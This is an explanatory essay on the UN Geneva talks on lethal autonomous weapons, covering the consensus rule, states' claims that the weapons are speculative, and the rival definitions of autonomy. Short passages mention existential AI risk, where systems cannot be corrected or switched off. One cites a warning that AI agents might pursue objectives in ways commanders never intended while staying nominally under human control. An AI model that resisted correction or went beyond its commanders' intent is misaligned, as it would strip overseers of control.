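# The charge of speculation in the Geneva talks on killer robots, and its later use against warnings of AI extinction

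## The Geneva talks, the weapons and the campaign

Since 2014, governments have met at UN talks in Geneva to discuss weapons that find and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners and newspapers call them killer robots. When campaigners asked for a treaty, some governments replied with a charge of speculation, the objection that a danger is too hypothetical to justify rules or attention now. Years later, people raised the same objection to warnings that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and some of them had sided with the campaigners in Geneva.

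An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Suppose a soldier launches a small armed drone towards a road behind enemy lines. The drone circles while its software compares the camera picture with stored images of tanks. When the software finds a match, the drone dives and explodes. The soldier chose the road and the time, but nobody chose that particular vehicle or checked that it was a tank. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video and decides whether to fire. Many weapons fall between these two, and states still dispute which of them count as autonomous.

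### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW is a framework convention whose specific rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers or explosives left behind after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

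The CCW's 128 states parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Supporters of a proposal have to keep revising it until the last objector gives way, or leave without an agreement. The rule also covers procedure, so one delegation can hold up a conference by refusing its agenda.

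Consensus is one reason the countries that build the most advanced weapons take part in the CCW, since nobody there can outvote them, and rules they helped write are more likely to affect what they build. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so a government that dislikes a proposed protocol could let the others adopt it and stay out. Consensus also lets that government prevent the others from adopting it.

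### The campaign and the talks, 2012 to 2026

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Its founders included Human Rights Watch and the Nobel Women's Initiative, whose chair, Jody Williams, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. The coalition took its methods from humanitarian disarmament, an approach to arms control that starts from the harm weapons do to people rather than the balance of forces between states. This approach produced the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, campaigners brought survivors, surgeons and casualty figures, and sympathetic governments wrote the treaty outside the CCW after the CCW, which works by consensus, had produced less than they wanted.

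In 2013 the Campaign had no such casualty figures. It was asking for a pre-emptive ban, one agreed before a weapon is in use. But it invoked a tradition that had always based its arguments on people already injured, so the charge of speculation was an obvious reply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | Non-governmental organisations found the Campaign |
| April 2013 | The Campaign launches in public |
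| 2013 | CCW states parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS |
| 2014, 2015, 2016 | Three informal meetings take place |
| 2016 | The Fifth Review Conference sets up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) |
| November 2017 | The GGE holds its first session |
| 2019 | States parties endorse a set of guiding principles |
| 2023 | States parties ask the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument |
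| September 2026 | The GGE agrees on a set of elements |
| 16 to 21 November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE a new mandate |

The name "Group of Governmental Experts" suggests a small panel, but every state party may take part, and international organisations and campaigners attend as well. Its record, which dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* sets out year by year, is largely one of delegations restating the same options. By 2018 there were four of them on the table:

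- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations
- a political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control over the use of force
- more discussion of how people and machines interact, and of how existing law applies
- no new legal measures, on the view that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already covers any such weapon

A year later, the GGE's report listed the same four options, still without agreement. The group's 2020 work ended in April 2021 with no substantive report, and later that year it again failed to agree on conclusions. In 2023 states parties asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final words meant that governments could work on one document whether or not they wanted a treaty. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the drafting of this document, which delegates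 called the rolling text. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on using LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Campaigners and many states instead say "meaningful human control", meaning the degree of human judgement over an attack that any rules must preserve.

Support for turning the draft into law grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's monitoring arm. The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, but only after American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions, as Løvold reports.

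Two proposals for a treaty mandate followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol before the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, also ending in a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

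### What states decided in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and was due to close that Friday, but it ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The GGE now has until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS. States neither committed to making that instrument legally binding nor ruled it out. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise describes the compromise as two years to suggest regulations that could be binding or optional.

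Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Stanciuc adds that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

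The weakening of the text over the week, which Løvold (2026) traces in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, is the clearest illustration of the consensus rule at work. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that has not been agreed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed able to explain, and then a protocol again. It next became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then lost the presumption. Under the draft at around two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half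 past three.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law on these weapons, and some of the account relies on corridor talk outside closed meetings. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, supports the account's outline. It also describes diplomats arguing through the night over a few words, after Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

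The loss of "negotiate" probably matters less than the loss of "protocol". United Nations bodies have written treaties under mandates to "elaborate" them, as the committee behind the 2024 convention on cybercrime did. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the GGE's specifies only an instrument. The group must also work by consensus, and states parties must then decide by consensus what to do with its draft, so a government opposed to binding rules will have at least two more chances to refuse them.

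The number of states that wanted more than this depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure from the middle of the conference, which includes states open to negotiating a binding protocol as well as those pressing for one. Reuters reported around 100. Løvold had written in October that 130 countries were signalling support for a new treaty, and 163 voted that month for a United Nations resolution on the subject, but a vote in New York commits a government to much less than a negotiating mandate in Geneva does. If all 98 states in the lowest count belong to the convention, about three-quarters of its members were willing to negotiate binding rules.

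Reactions were similarly divided. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, welcomed the outcome as a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the Geneva Conventions, had wanted binding rules within a year. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk. By then campaigners were citing weapons already in use in Ukraine and elsewhere, which they could not have done in 2013.

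### Existential risk and the second charge

Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the critics in Geneva, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and also warns about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. The usual worry is that developers will build systems more capable than people, fail to give them the intended aims, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off.

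Human extinction caused by AI is a different danger from the one on the agenda in Geneva. It does not depend on anyone arming a machine, whereas the danger discussed in Geneva involves weapons such as the drone over the road, which needs only enough intelligence to recognise a tank. The word "existential" can be misleading because it is used for both. The Associated Press reports that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups frame autonomous weapons as an "existential" debate, but they are not predicting extinction; they want action before such weapons become too common to regulate easily.

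People who fear extinction argue from how they expect very capable systems to behave, and from misbehaviour in existing systems. They cannot argue from past cases, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. The Campaign was in roughly the same position in 2013, and people who warn of extinction have received a similar reply, including from some people in the Campaign.

Governments in Geneva said that a treaty was premature because no lethal autonomous weapons existed yet and nobody could sensibly write rules for a weapon nobody had seen. Campaigners against those weapons later said that AI capable of ending humanity was conjecture, and that talking about it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

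## What states said when they called the discussion speculative

The fullest statement of the charge is the Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a three-page working paper for the GGE's session that April. Russia wrote that the major problem with the group's work was "speculative discussions divorced from reality". It said this happened because no LAWS were in operation and states had no shared understanding of what LAWS were.

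These causes are related. Russia explained that some states applied the term LAWS to semi-autonomous and automated systems, and so believed that such weapons were already in wide use, while others reserved it for future machines with advanced AI, and so believed that none existed. Whether anyone was operating LAWS therefore depended on the definition a delegation chose, and Russia chose the one under which they did not yet exist.

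### Why Russia left out existing weapons

Russia argued that existing highly automated systems should not count as LAWS because they had proved themselves in use. It said that they often worked more efficiently than people, that they were selective enough about their targets to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that states should keep them. Russia also opposed any discussion of drones, which it described as one group of these existing systems. Efficiency, selectivity and compliance with the law are reasons to keep a weapon, but a weapon can have all three and still be autonomous.

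Russia rejected a definition based on two functions, identifying a target and giving the command to hit it, objecting that it would cover highly automated weapons that armies already had. Russia thus accepted that existing weapons performed both functions. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system by nearly the same two functions, so Russia had all but conceded that autonomous weapons, as the US defines them, already existed.

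Russia also objected that machines sometimes perform the two functions better than people, and that a definition built on them would suggest that states meant to take them back from machines. It further argued that a machine performs them only because people have programmed it to, so humans are always involved. But this last argument applies equally to any future weapon. If programming counts as human control, nobody could ever build a fully autonomous weapon, and the GGE would have nothing to discuss.

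The paper also reproduced a Russian defence ministry definition of "autonomous weapons system" that allows for remote control. The definition excludes munitions but would cover an armed vehicle that a soldier drives from a distance.

Russia still wanted the talks to continue. It wanted the GGE to work out what future LAWS with an "advanced" level of AI could be. It saw the ultimate goal as exploring how best to use such weapons while keeping human control, in whatever form each state preferred. A discussion confined to machines that nobody has built is bound to be speculative, so Russia was asking for more of the speculation it had complained about.

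### Four claims that states ran together

When delegates called the subject speculative or premature, they could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The weapons do not exist yet | Israel (2013, 2019), Russia (2017, 2018), France, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria (2018); also Mexico (2016) and China (2019), which wanted a treaty |
| Nobody can define them yet | Israel (2017); Russia (2018) in the weaker form that states had no shared definition and needed one |
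| Rules are premature | The United States (2017, 2019), the United Kingdom, France and Germany (2017), Australia (2018), Russia (2019, 2021, 2024) |
| Nobody may ever build them | Robert Work, a former US official (2019) |

### The claim that the weapons do not exist

The claim that killer robots do not exist predates the talks. Israel said in November 2013 that these weapons "do not exist currently", according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions. Maayan, an Israeli diplomat, repeated the point six years later in *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, telling states parties that they were discussing weapons "that do not yet exist, with more unknowns than knowns".

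In a paper of 10 November 2017, Russia called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion (quoted in Defense One, *Russia to the United Nations*). In August 2018, an unnamed foreign ministry official told the newspaper Kommersant that the technology had no operational models yet (The Moscow Times, 2018).

France, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria took the same view in the GGE in April 2018, according to Pytlak's *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (2018). The title comes from a Chinese remark that some delegates were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. Pytlak described those who believed the weapons did not exist as a small group.

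The United States came close to making the claim. In April 2016 its delegation said that it had come to talk about "future weapons" (Meier 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*). It said that no existing weapon was a LAWS, including remotely piloted aircraft, torpedoes and other homing munitions, and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. It ruled these weapons out even though it considered a definition of LAWS unnecessary at that stage.

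India is often grouped with these states. Human Rights Watch (2025) named it with Israel, Russia and the United States as a country that had repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations. But opposing a treaty does not imply believing that the weapons do not exist, and the organisation's 2020 survey records no such claim by India. It records India's worries that the outcome might widen the technology gap between states and that talk of meaningful human control might legitimise the weapons.

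Some supporters of new legal limits also accepted that the weapons did not yet exist. China told the UN General Assembly in October 2019 that LAWS were a concept of future weapons "yet non-existent", and in the same sentence called for a legally binding instrument, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019). Mexico had said in April 2016 that a ban would be preventive because the weapons did not exist. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's global coordinator, said that the Campaign was concerned with future weapons because it wanted a pre-emptive ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019). Both sides largely agreed at the time that the weapons did not exist, but they disagreed about what followed from that.

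### The claim that nobody can define them

In November 2017 Israel said that it was "too early" even to attempt to define autonomous weapons, while the United Kingdom said that it was too early to ban them because states had not yet defined them. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, called this a catch-22 for anyone who needed consensus. Even if each government was consistent, the two positions together could stop a treaty, because the United Kingdom made a ban depend on the definition that Israel wanted to delay.

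Russia wanted a definition, but it set demanding conditions. The definition had to make sense to scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and to allow for future development. It could not rest on functions alone, divide weapons into good and bad, or hinder peaceful robotics. A definition that met all these conditions would be hard to write and even harder to use in a prohibition, because a prohibition has to treat some weapons as unacceptable.

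The American position was different again, and press reports simplified it. Common Dreams' *'These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, drawing on the Associated Press, reported that the United States had called it premature to develop a definition. The United States' working paper for the same meeting, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), called a working definition "unnecessary". It said that a definition written to describe weapons that states should ban would be "premature and counterproductive", because delegates would start negotiating over what it covered before they understood the issues. The United States clearly thought a definition was possible, since it attached the Pentagon's, which officials had written after considering existing weapons.

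The American paper also contains a good argument against waiting for a definition. The United States observed that lawyers usually write a definition to serve a particular rule, as they did when an earlier CCW protocol restricted mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance. If so, states can settle the rule and the definition together, which makes the British demand for a definition first much weaker. Egypt, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly noted that states had banned blinding lasers without defining them in advance.

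### The claim that rules are premature

A state can call rules premature whether or not it thinks the weapons exist. Acheson recorded that in November 2017 the United States and the United Kingdom said it was too early to support a prohibition, and that France and Germany called one premature. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead, but the United States declined to support that too. Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, said in March 2018 that it was premature to consider a ban.

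Israel tended to address the pace and tone of the discussion. Yaron (2017), speaking for the Israeli mission, asked for a "careful and incremental" approach and a realistic discussion that avoided "apocalyptic scenarios". Earlier that month, the United States had warned that focusing too much on the machine could stir up fears based more on science fiction than on fact.

Russia used the word "premature" most broadly. At the UN General Assembly in October 2018 it called the whole issue "extremely premature and speculative", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. In August 2019, while delegates argued over the GGE's report into the early morning, Russia said it was premature to discuss the potential dangers of LAWS "until they're produced". That wording comes from the Campaign's *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*, an opponent's account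 that quotes only fragments. The remark is consistent with Russia's written papers but goes further than its April 2018 objection to hasty definitions, because it would have states wait to discuss a weapon's dangers until somebody had it.

At that meeting, Russia and the United States both called a treaty premature. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that they and Israel still held this view two years later. By then, Russia's written reasons had shifted. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) argued mainly that existing law was sufficient. It rejected both a treaty and a moratorium, and called even talks on rules of conduct premature.

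The Russian Federation used the word again in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, but did not claim there that LAWS do not exist. Russia called it "common knowledge" that they could outperform human operators and make fewer errors. Perhaps "could" referred to expected performance, since Russia still described the technologies as emerging. Even so, Russia was confident about how the weapons would perform, so it was no longer objecting that nobody knew enough about them. It still considered rules premature, but the submission omitted the original reason for that view.

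### Robert Work and the weapon that may never exist

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who had led the Pentagon's push for AI, went further than these delegations. At a conference in August 2019, he said that the weapon the Campaign wanted to ban, one that chose its own targets without supervision, did not exist and might not be technically feasible. Even if it were feasible, he said, there was no evidence that a western army would use it. He complained that campaigners would accept the deaths of more American soldiers and more civilians "on the off chance" that it might exist one day, and called this immoral.

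Banning a weapon that will never exist cannot cause deaths, so the argument holds only if the ban also covers other weapons. Work did say that the Campaign's wording was broad enough to prohibit AI that helps analysts and pilots find the right target, but narrower wording could meet that objection. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who supported a ban but did not belong to the Campaign, told Breaking Defense that Work could propose treaty language that spared the beneficial uses. Russell also pointed out that Work had offered no way to stop armies from building small autonomous weapons in large numbers, an outcome Work considered unlikely.

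Work was himself willing to raise hypothetical dangers. In the same talk, he asked the audience to imagine an AI system that would launch nuclear weapons when certain conditions were met, and another in a Chinese command centre that recommended a pre-emptive strike. He found these much more alarming than any individual weapon. He therefore disagreed with the Campaign about which imagined danger was likely and serious enough to act on.

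Work no longer held office, and the governments discussed here did not claim that LAWS would never exist. The nearest parallel is a World Economic Forum commentary (2018), which said that a machine meeting the unusually demanding British definition "may well never" exist.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for these states is that people who write rules for a weapon they have not seen may draw the line in the wrong place, and this holds even if the weapon is possible. The United States warned that engineers would soon make obsolete any rule that named particular kinds of software. A rule drawn too widely may also prohibit something that would have saved lives. Russia's example was the guided bomb, which endangers fewer civilians than an unguided bomb aimed at the same target. Both governments added that people often change their minds about a technology once they have experience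 of it.

The existing law of armed conflict would also cover autonomous weapons while states waited, because it applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. A commander who used an autonomous weapon against civilians would already be breaking it. Russia argued in 2017 that a badly written prohibition might hamper civilian robotics, because the same technology has both civilian and military uses. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, told Defense One that the Russians were themselves unsure how AI-driven military robots would work in practice, so some of Russia's caution may have been sincere.

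This argument is strong against a treaty full of technical categories, but weaker against a rule that people must keep control over attacks, because such a rule need not specify the machine. The United States argued that the law should focus on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, rather than on how sophisticated its software is. That points towards the kind of rule the Campaign wanted, although the United States did not draw this conclusion and preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The appeal to existing law was also less reassuring to Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan, which told the GGE that autonomous weapons could not comply with it.

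States also applied the plea of ignorance unevenly. Israel told the 2019 meeting that the unknowns outnumbered the knowns, then asked delegates to keep in mind the advantages LAWS might bring, such as more precise targeting and less risk to civilians. But a state that knows too little about a weapon to judge its dangers also knows too little to judge its benefits. It cannot reasonably treat the harms as speculation and the benefits as a reason for delay, though it can reasonably ask others to consider both, or to put both aside until there is a weapon to examine.

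The Campaign found a similar inconsistency in the GGE's plans. In a June 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it asked why states should discuss "best practices" if LAWS did not yet exist. In 2016, the United States had proposed a best-practices document on how governments should review the legality of new weapons. That document would have covered any weapon that used advanced technology, so it would have had a use even if no one built LAWS.

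### Russian manufacturers and revocable pledges

Responding to Russia's 2017 paper, Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Defense One that it was "a bit incongruous" for Russia to say the weapons did not exist while its own companies claimed to be developing them. Others who had attended the talks made the same point, and noted that Kalashnikov, the rifle manufacturer, was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing.

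Scharre's reply weakens the inference that states could safely wait, but it does not refute the claim that LAWS did not exist. A sales brochure does not prove that a weapon works, and arms companies have strong reason to exaggerate. Russia could also have replied that Kalashnikov's products were highly automated systems of the kind it did not count as LAWS. The case for waiting is further weakened by Bendett's research, which found that the Russian defence ministry had started a programme in 2014 to develop military robots through 2025 and that at least ten of its research centres were studying autonomy in warfare. Because it was funding this work, Russia had better grounds than most states for expecting such weapons to exist.

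The Campaign addressed a different reassurance, that responsible governments would never use such weapons. Wareham, in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, told the GGE on 15 November 2017 that many states had said LAWS did not exist and had pledged not to acquire them. Wareham welcomed these commitments but said that policy "can expire, be overridden, and replaced", so the Campaign wanted national laws and a treaty. France had said in 2013 that it did not intend to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and Canada said that it had no plans ever to do so. A later government in either country could reverse such a statement without breaking any international obligation. States can also withdraw from a treaty, but withdrawal is a public act that other governments can respond to.

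The answer applies more strongly to the United States, which had not made even this kind of pledge. Work listed policy as one of the things that would keep the American military from using an unsupervised weapon. But Meier had told the CCW in 2016 that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither encouraged nor prohibited their development.

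## How definitions decide whether the weapons exist

The Pentagon's directive also defines an autonomous weapon, and by that definition the United States had owned such weapons for more than thirty years when Meier spoke. The US Navy brought the Phalanx into service in 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. On its automatic setting, it detects a missile, tracks it and fires by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. The claim that LAWS do not exist therefore requires a definition that excludes the Phalanx, and some governments had such a definition.

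### Definitions based on what a weapon does

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if somebody supervises it and can stop it. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected. For example, a missile that steers itself after a pilot fires it at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous.

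The ICRC's 2021 position is close to this, describing autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The weapon strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits a general target profile, so the user may never know which target it hit. Some governments drew on an ICRC definition for their own, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report summarising states' views.

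Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and a weapon with the electronics of the 1970s can meet both.

### Definitions based on what a machine understands

British military doctrine defined autonomy much more narrowly. From 2011, and again in a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would choose among several courses of action to achieve what its commander wanted, without depending on human oversight. An officer might tell it to keep a valley clear of enemy forces and let it decide how. The ministry called a machine that follows set rules in response to its sensors "automated", however many targets it attacked. It added that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Britain gave up little by promising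 this, because nobody could then have built an aircraft that met the ministry's definition.

China's position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- lethality, meaning a large enough payload to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets
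- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

China described the list as a minimum, so a weapon would need all five characteristics, and perhaps others, to count as an autonomous weapon. It is hard to see which army would want such a weapon, since commanders like to be able to call off an attack and the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2022 China proposed using the same five characteristics to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and classing those that people can control and suspend as acceptable. By then it was treating the 2018 list as a description of only the worst autonomous weapons.

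### The description that delegates wrote in Geneva

The GGE on LAWS bases its own description on what a weapon does. Its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components with at least one weapon. Once in use, the system must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator steps in to do any of those tasks. Under sub-paragraph A, a system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Under B, it still counts if somebody uses it in a way that kills no one, for instance to destroy equipment. Under C, states may later change the description or exclude certain types of system.

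The word "identify" was the most contested of the three verbs. Delegates dropped it in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter. Each extra verb gives a government another way to claim that a weapon falls outside the description, by pointing to some human contribution to that one function. In den Bosch added sub-paragraph A to address this worry, but Acheson (2026) reported in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that a few observers thought it inadequate.

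By June 2026 the wording had changed slightly. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes a version in which "functionally integrated" describes the technological components rather than the whole combination. Russia cared about this phrase because it wanted the description to cover a system whose sensors, command post and launcher are in different places, as well as one that carries everything in a single unit.

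The larger change was in sub-paragraph A, which now also had an exclusion. A system still counted if people had designed or programmed it to look for a set of potential targets, but not if those planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion closely matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

### Five machines, five answers

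The table applies each definition to the same five machines. "Yes" means the machine counts as an autonomous weapon, or as a LAWS in the Chinese and GGE columns. The entries follow from the wording of the definitions, and governments would dispute several of them.

| Machine | US directive | ICRC | Former UK test | China, 2018 | GGE, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun on automatic | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless states later exclude it |
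| Loitering munition that homes on radar emissions | Yes, if nobody chose the particular radar | Yes, if nobody chose the particular radar | No | No | Yes, if nobody chose the particular radar |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | Yes, in rudimentary form | No | No | Doubtful |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | No, if the operator had chosen the target | No, if the operator had chosen the target | No | No | No, if the operator had chosen the target |
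| Armed machine that sets its own goals | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if it is also unstoppable and indiscriminate | Yes |

**The ship's gun.** The American "yes" is consistent with the 2016 US statement about Patriot and Aegis only if lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are a narrower class than autonomous weapon systems. Britain would have called the gun automated rather than autonomous. The gun also fails more than one of China's criteria, because the crew can switch it off and it does not learn.

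Israel's Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that hunts radars and carries a warhead. According to Sari's Lieber Institute article, a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People decide in advance that such radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be, but the Harpy determines which radar to destroy.

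If the crew instead sends the same munition against one radar they have already located and chosen, the GGE's exclusion applies. The same machine can be a LAWS on one flight and an ordinary guided weapon on the next, so it is hard to count how many LAWS an army owns. China, which bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, has a test that excludes the Harpy on either flight, because the weapon neither attacks at random nor learns.

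A simple anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough to press its plate. Whether it "selects" a target depends on how much judgement the word implies. The ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon avoided the question by leaving them out of its directive. A simple mine can kill, needs no operator, usually cannot be called off and does not distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it may meet every criterion on the Chinese list except the ability to evolve.

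The GGE entry is doubtful because of the word "identify". A mine triggered by a pressure plate does not identify its target, but some modern mines compare sound and vibration with the signature of a tank, so they fit the definition better. Such a mine would not need AI to qualify, as Chile pointed out when delegates discussed the text on 31 August 2026. China argued the same day for leaving out technologies that have existed for a long time and conventional weapons that international law already regulates (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine-made transcript). That would exclude mines, which have their own CCW protocol.

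Jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its pilot. If the pilot had already chosen a particular vehicle as the target, the drone is only completing a human choice. But if that vehicle escapes and the drone selects another target itself, it becomes an autonomous weapon under the American, ICRC and GGE wordings. The Pentagon's directive requires designers to prevent this in semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. The argument over a drone that may have hunted soldiers in Libya in 2020 is largely about which of these it did.

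Brazil raised a harder case, in which a munition might search for its assigned target for hours or even days, and the surroundings could change completely before it struck. Brazil distinguished this from existing "fire-and-forget" missiles, which fly briefly, so it wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it ranges, according to the afternoon transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

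**The machine with its own goals.** The table assumes that this machine is armed and attacks without human approval. The British entry is only "probably" because the doctrine described a machine that understands its commander's intent, and one with its own goals might understand an order and ignore it. China's test would still exclude it if someone could switch it off. Under the December rolling text it is clearly a LAWS, and states should ensure that no LAWS can significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The GGE was treating the ability to rewrite the mission as a fault to guard against in autonomous weapons, whereas Britain and China had defined the whole class by similarly advanced abilities.

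Under the British and Chinese definitions, only the last machine in the table could qualify, and no army is known to have one. A delegate using either definition could truthfully say that LAWS did not exist. Under the American and ICRC definitions, LAWS had existed since at least 1980. The disagreement was over definitions, so facts about the weapons would not settle it.

### A weapon that stays in the future

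In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence said in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that the British definition was "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments". The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate and made a common definition harder to reach. It asked the government to bring the wording into line within eight months, but the government replied that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it. The ministry later stopped relying on the test in its definition, and in 2023 a second Lords committee criticised the government for having no operational definition.

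The Lords' objection in 2018 was mainly diplomatic, but the British definition also has a logical problem, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine understands an intention. Engineers can check whether a weapon chose its own target. Even if it did, an official using the definition can reply that the weapon was following its programming and so was merely automated, and can say the same of every later weapon. The definition allows that autonomous weapons could exist, but it lets a government put off admitting that it has one for as long as it likes.

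Technology may have weakened this defence. AI agents now turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out, which at least imitates what the doctrine described. INHR, which runs expert dialogues on military AI, raised such systems with the GGE in August 2026, warning that an agent could remain nominally under human control while pursuing its objective in ways its commander never intended. Whether such an agent "understands" anything is still debatable, so the old definition would probably have led to a dispute over that word.

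China's list combines a description of the weapon with reasons for condemning it, so a treaty limited to weapons on the list would mostly forbid what the law already forbids. The rolling text first describes LAWS and then separately prohibits those that are inherently indiscriminate. In August 2026, South Africa proposed covering only weapons able to "positively" identify a target, in order to introduce certainty and reliability. Read literally, this would cause the opposite problem by excluding the least reliable weapons, because a machine that could not identify its targets with certainty would not be a LAWS.

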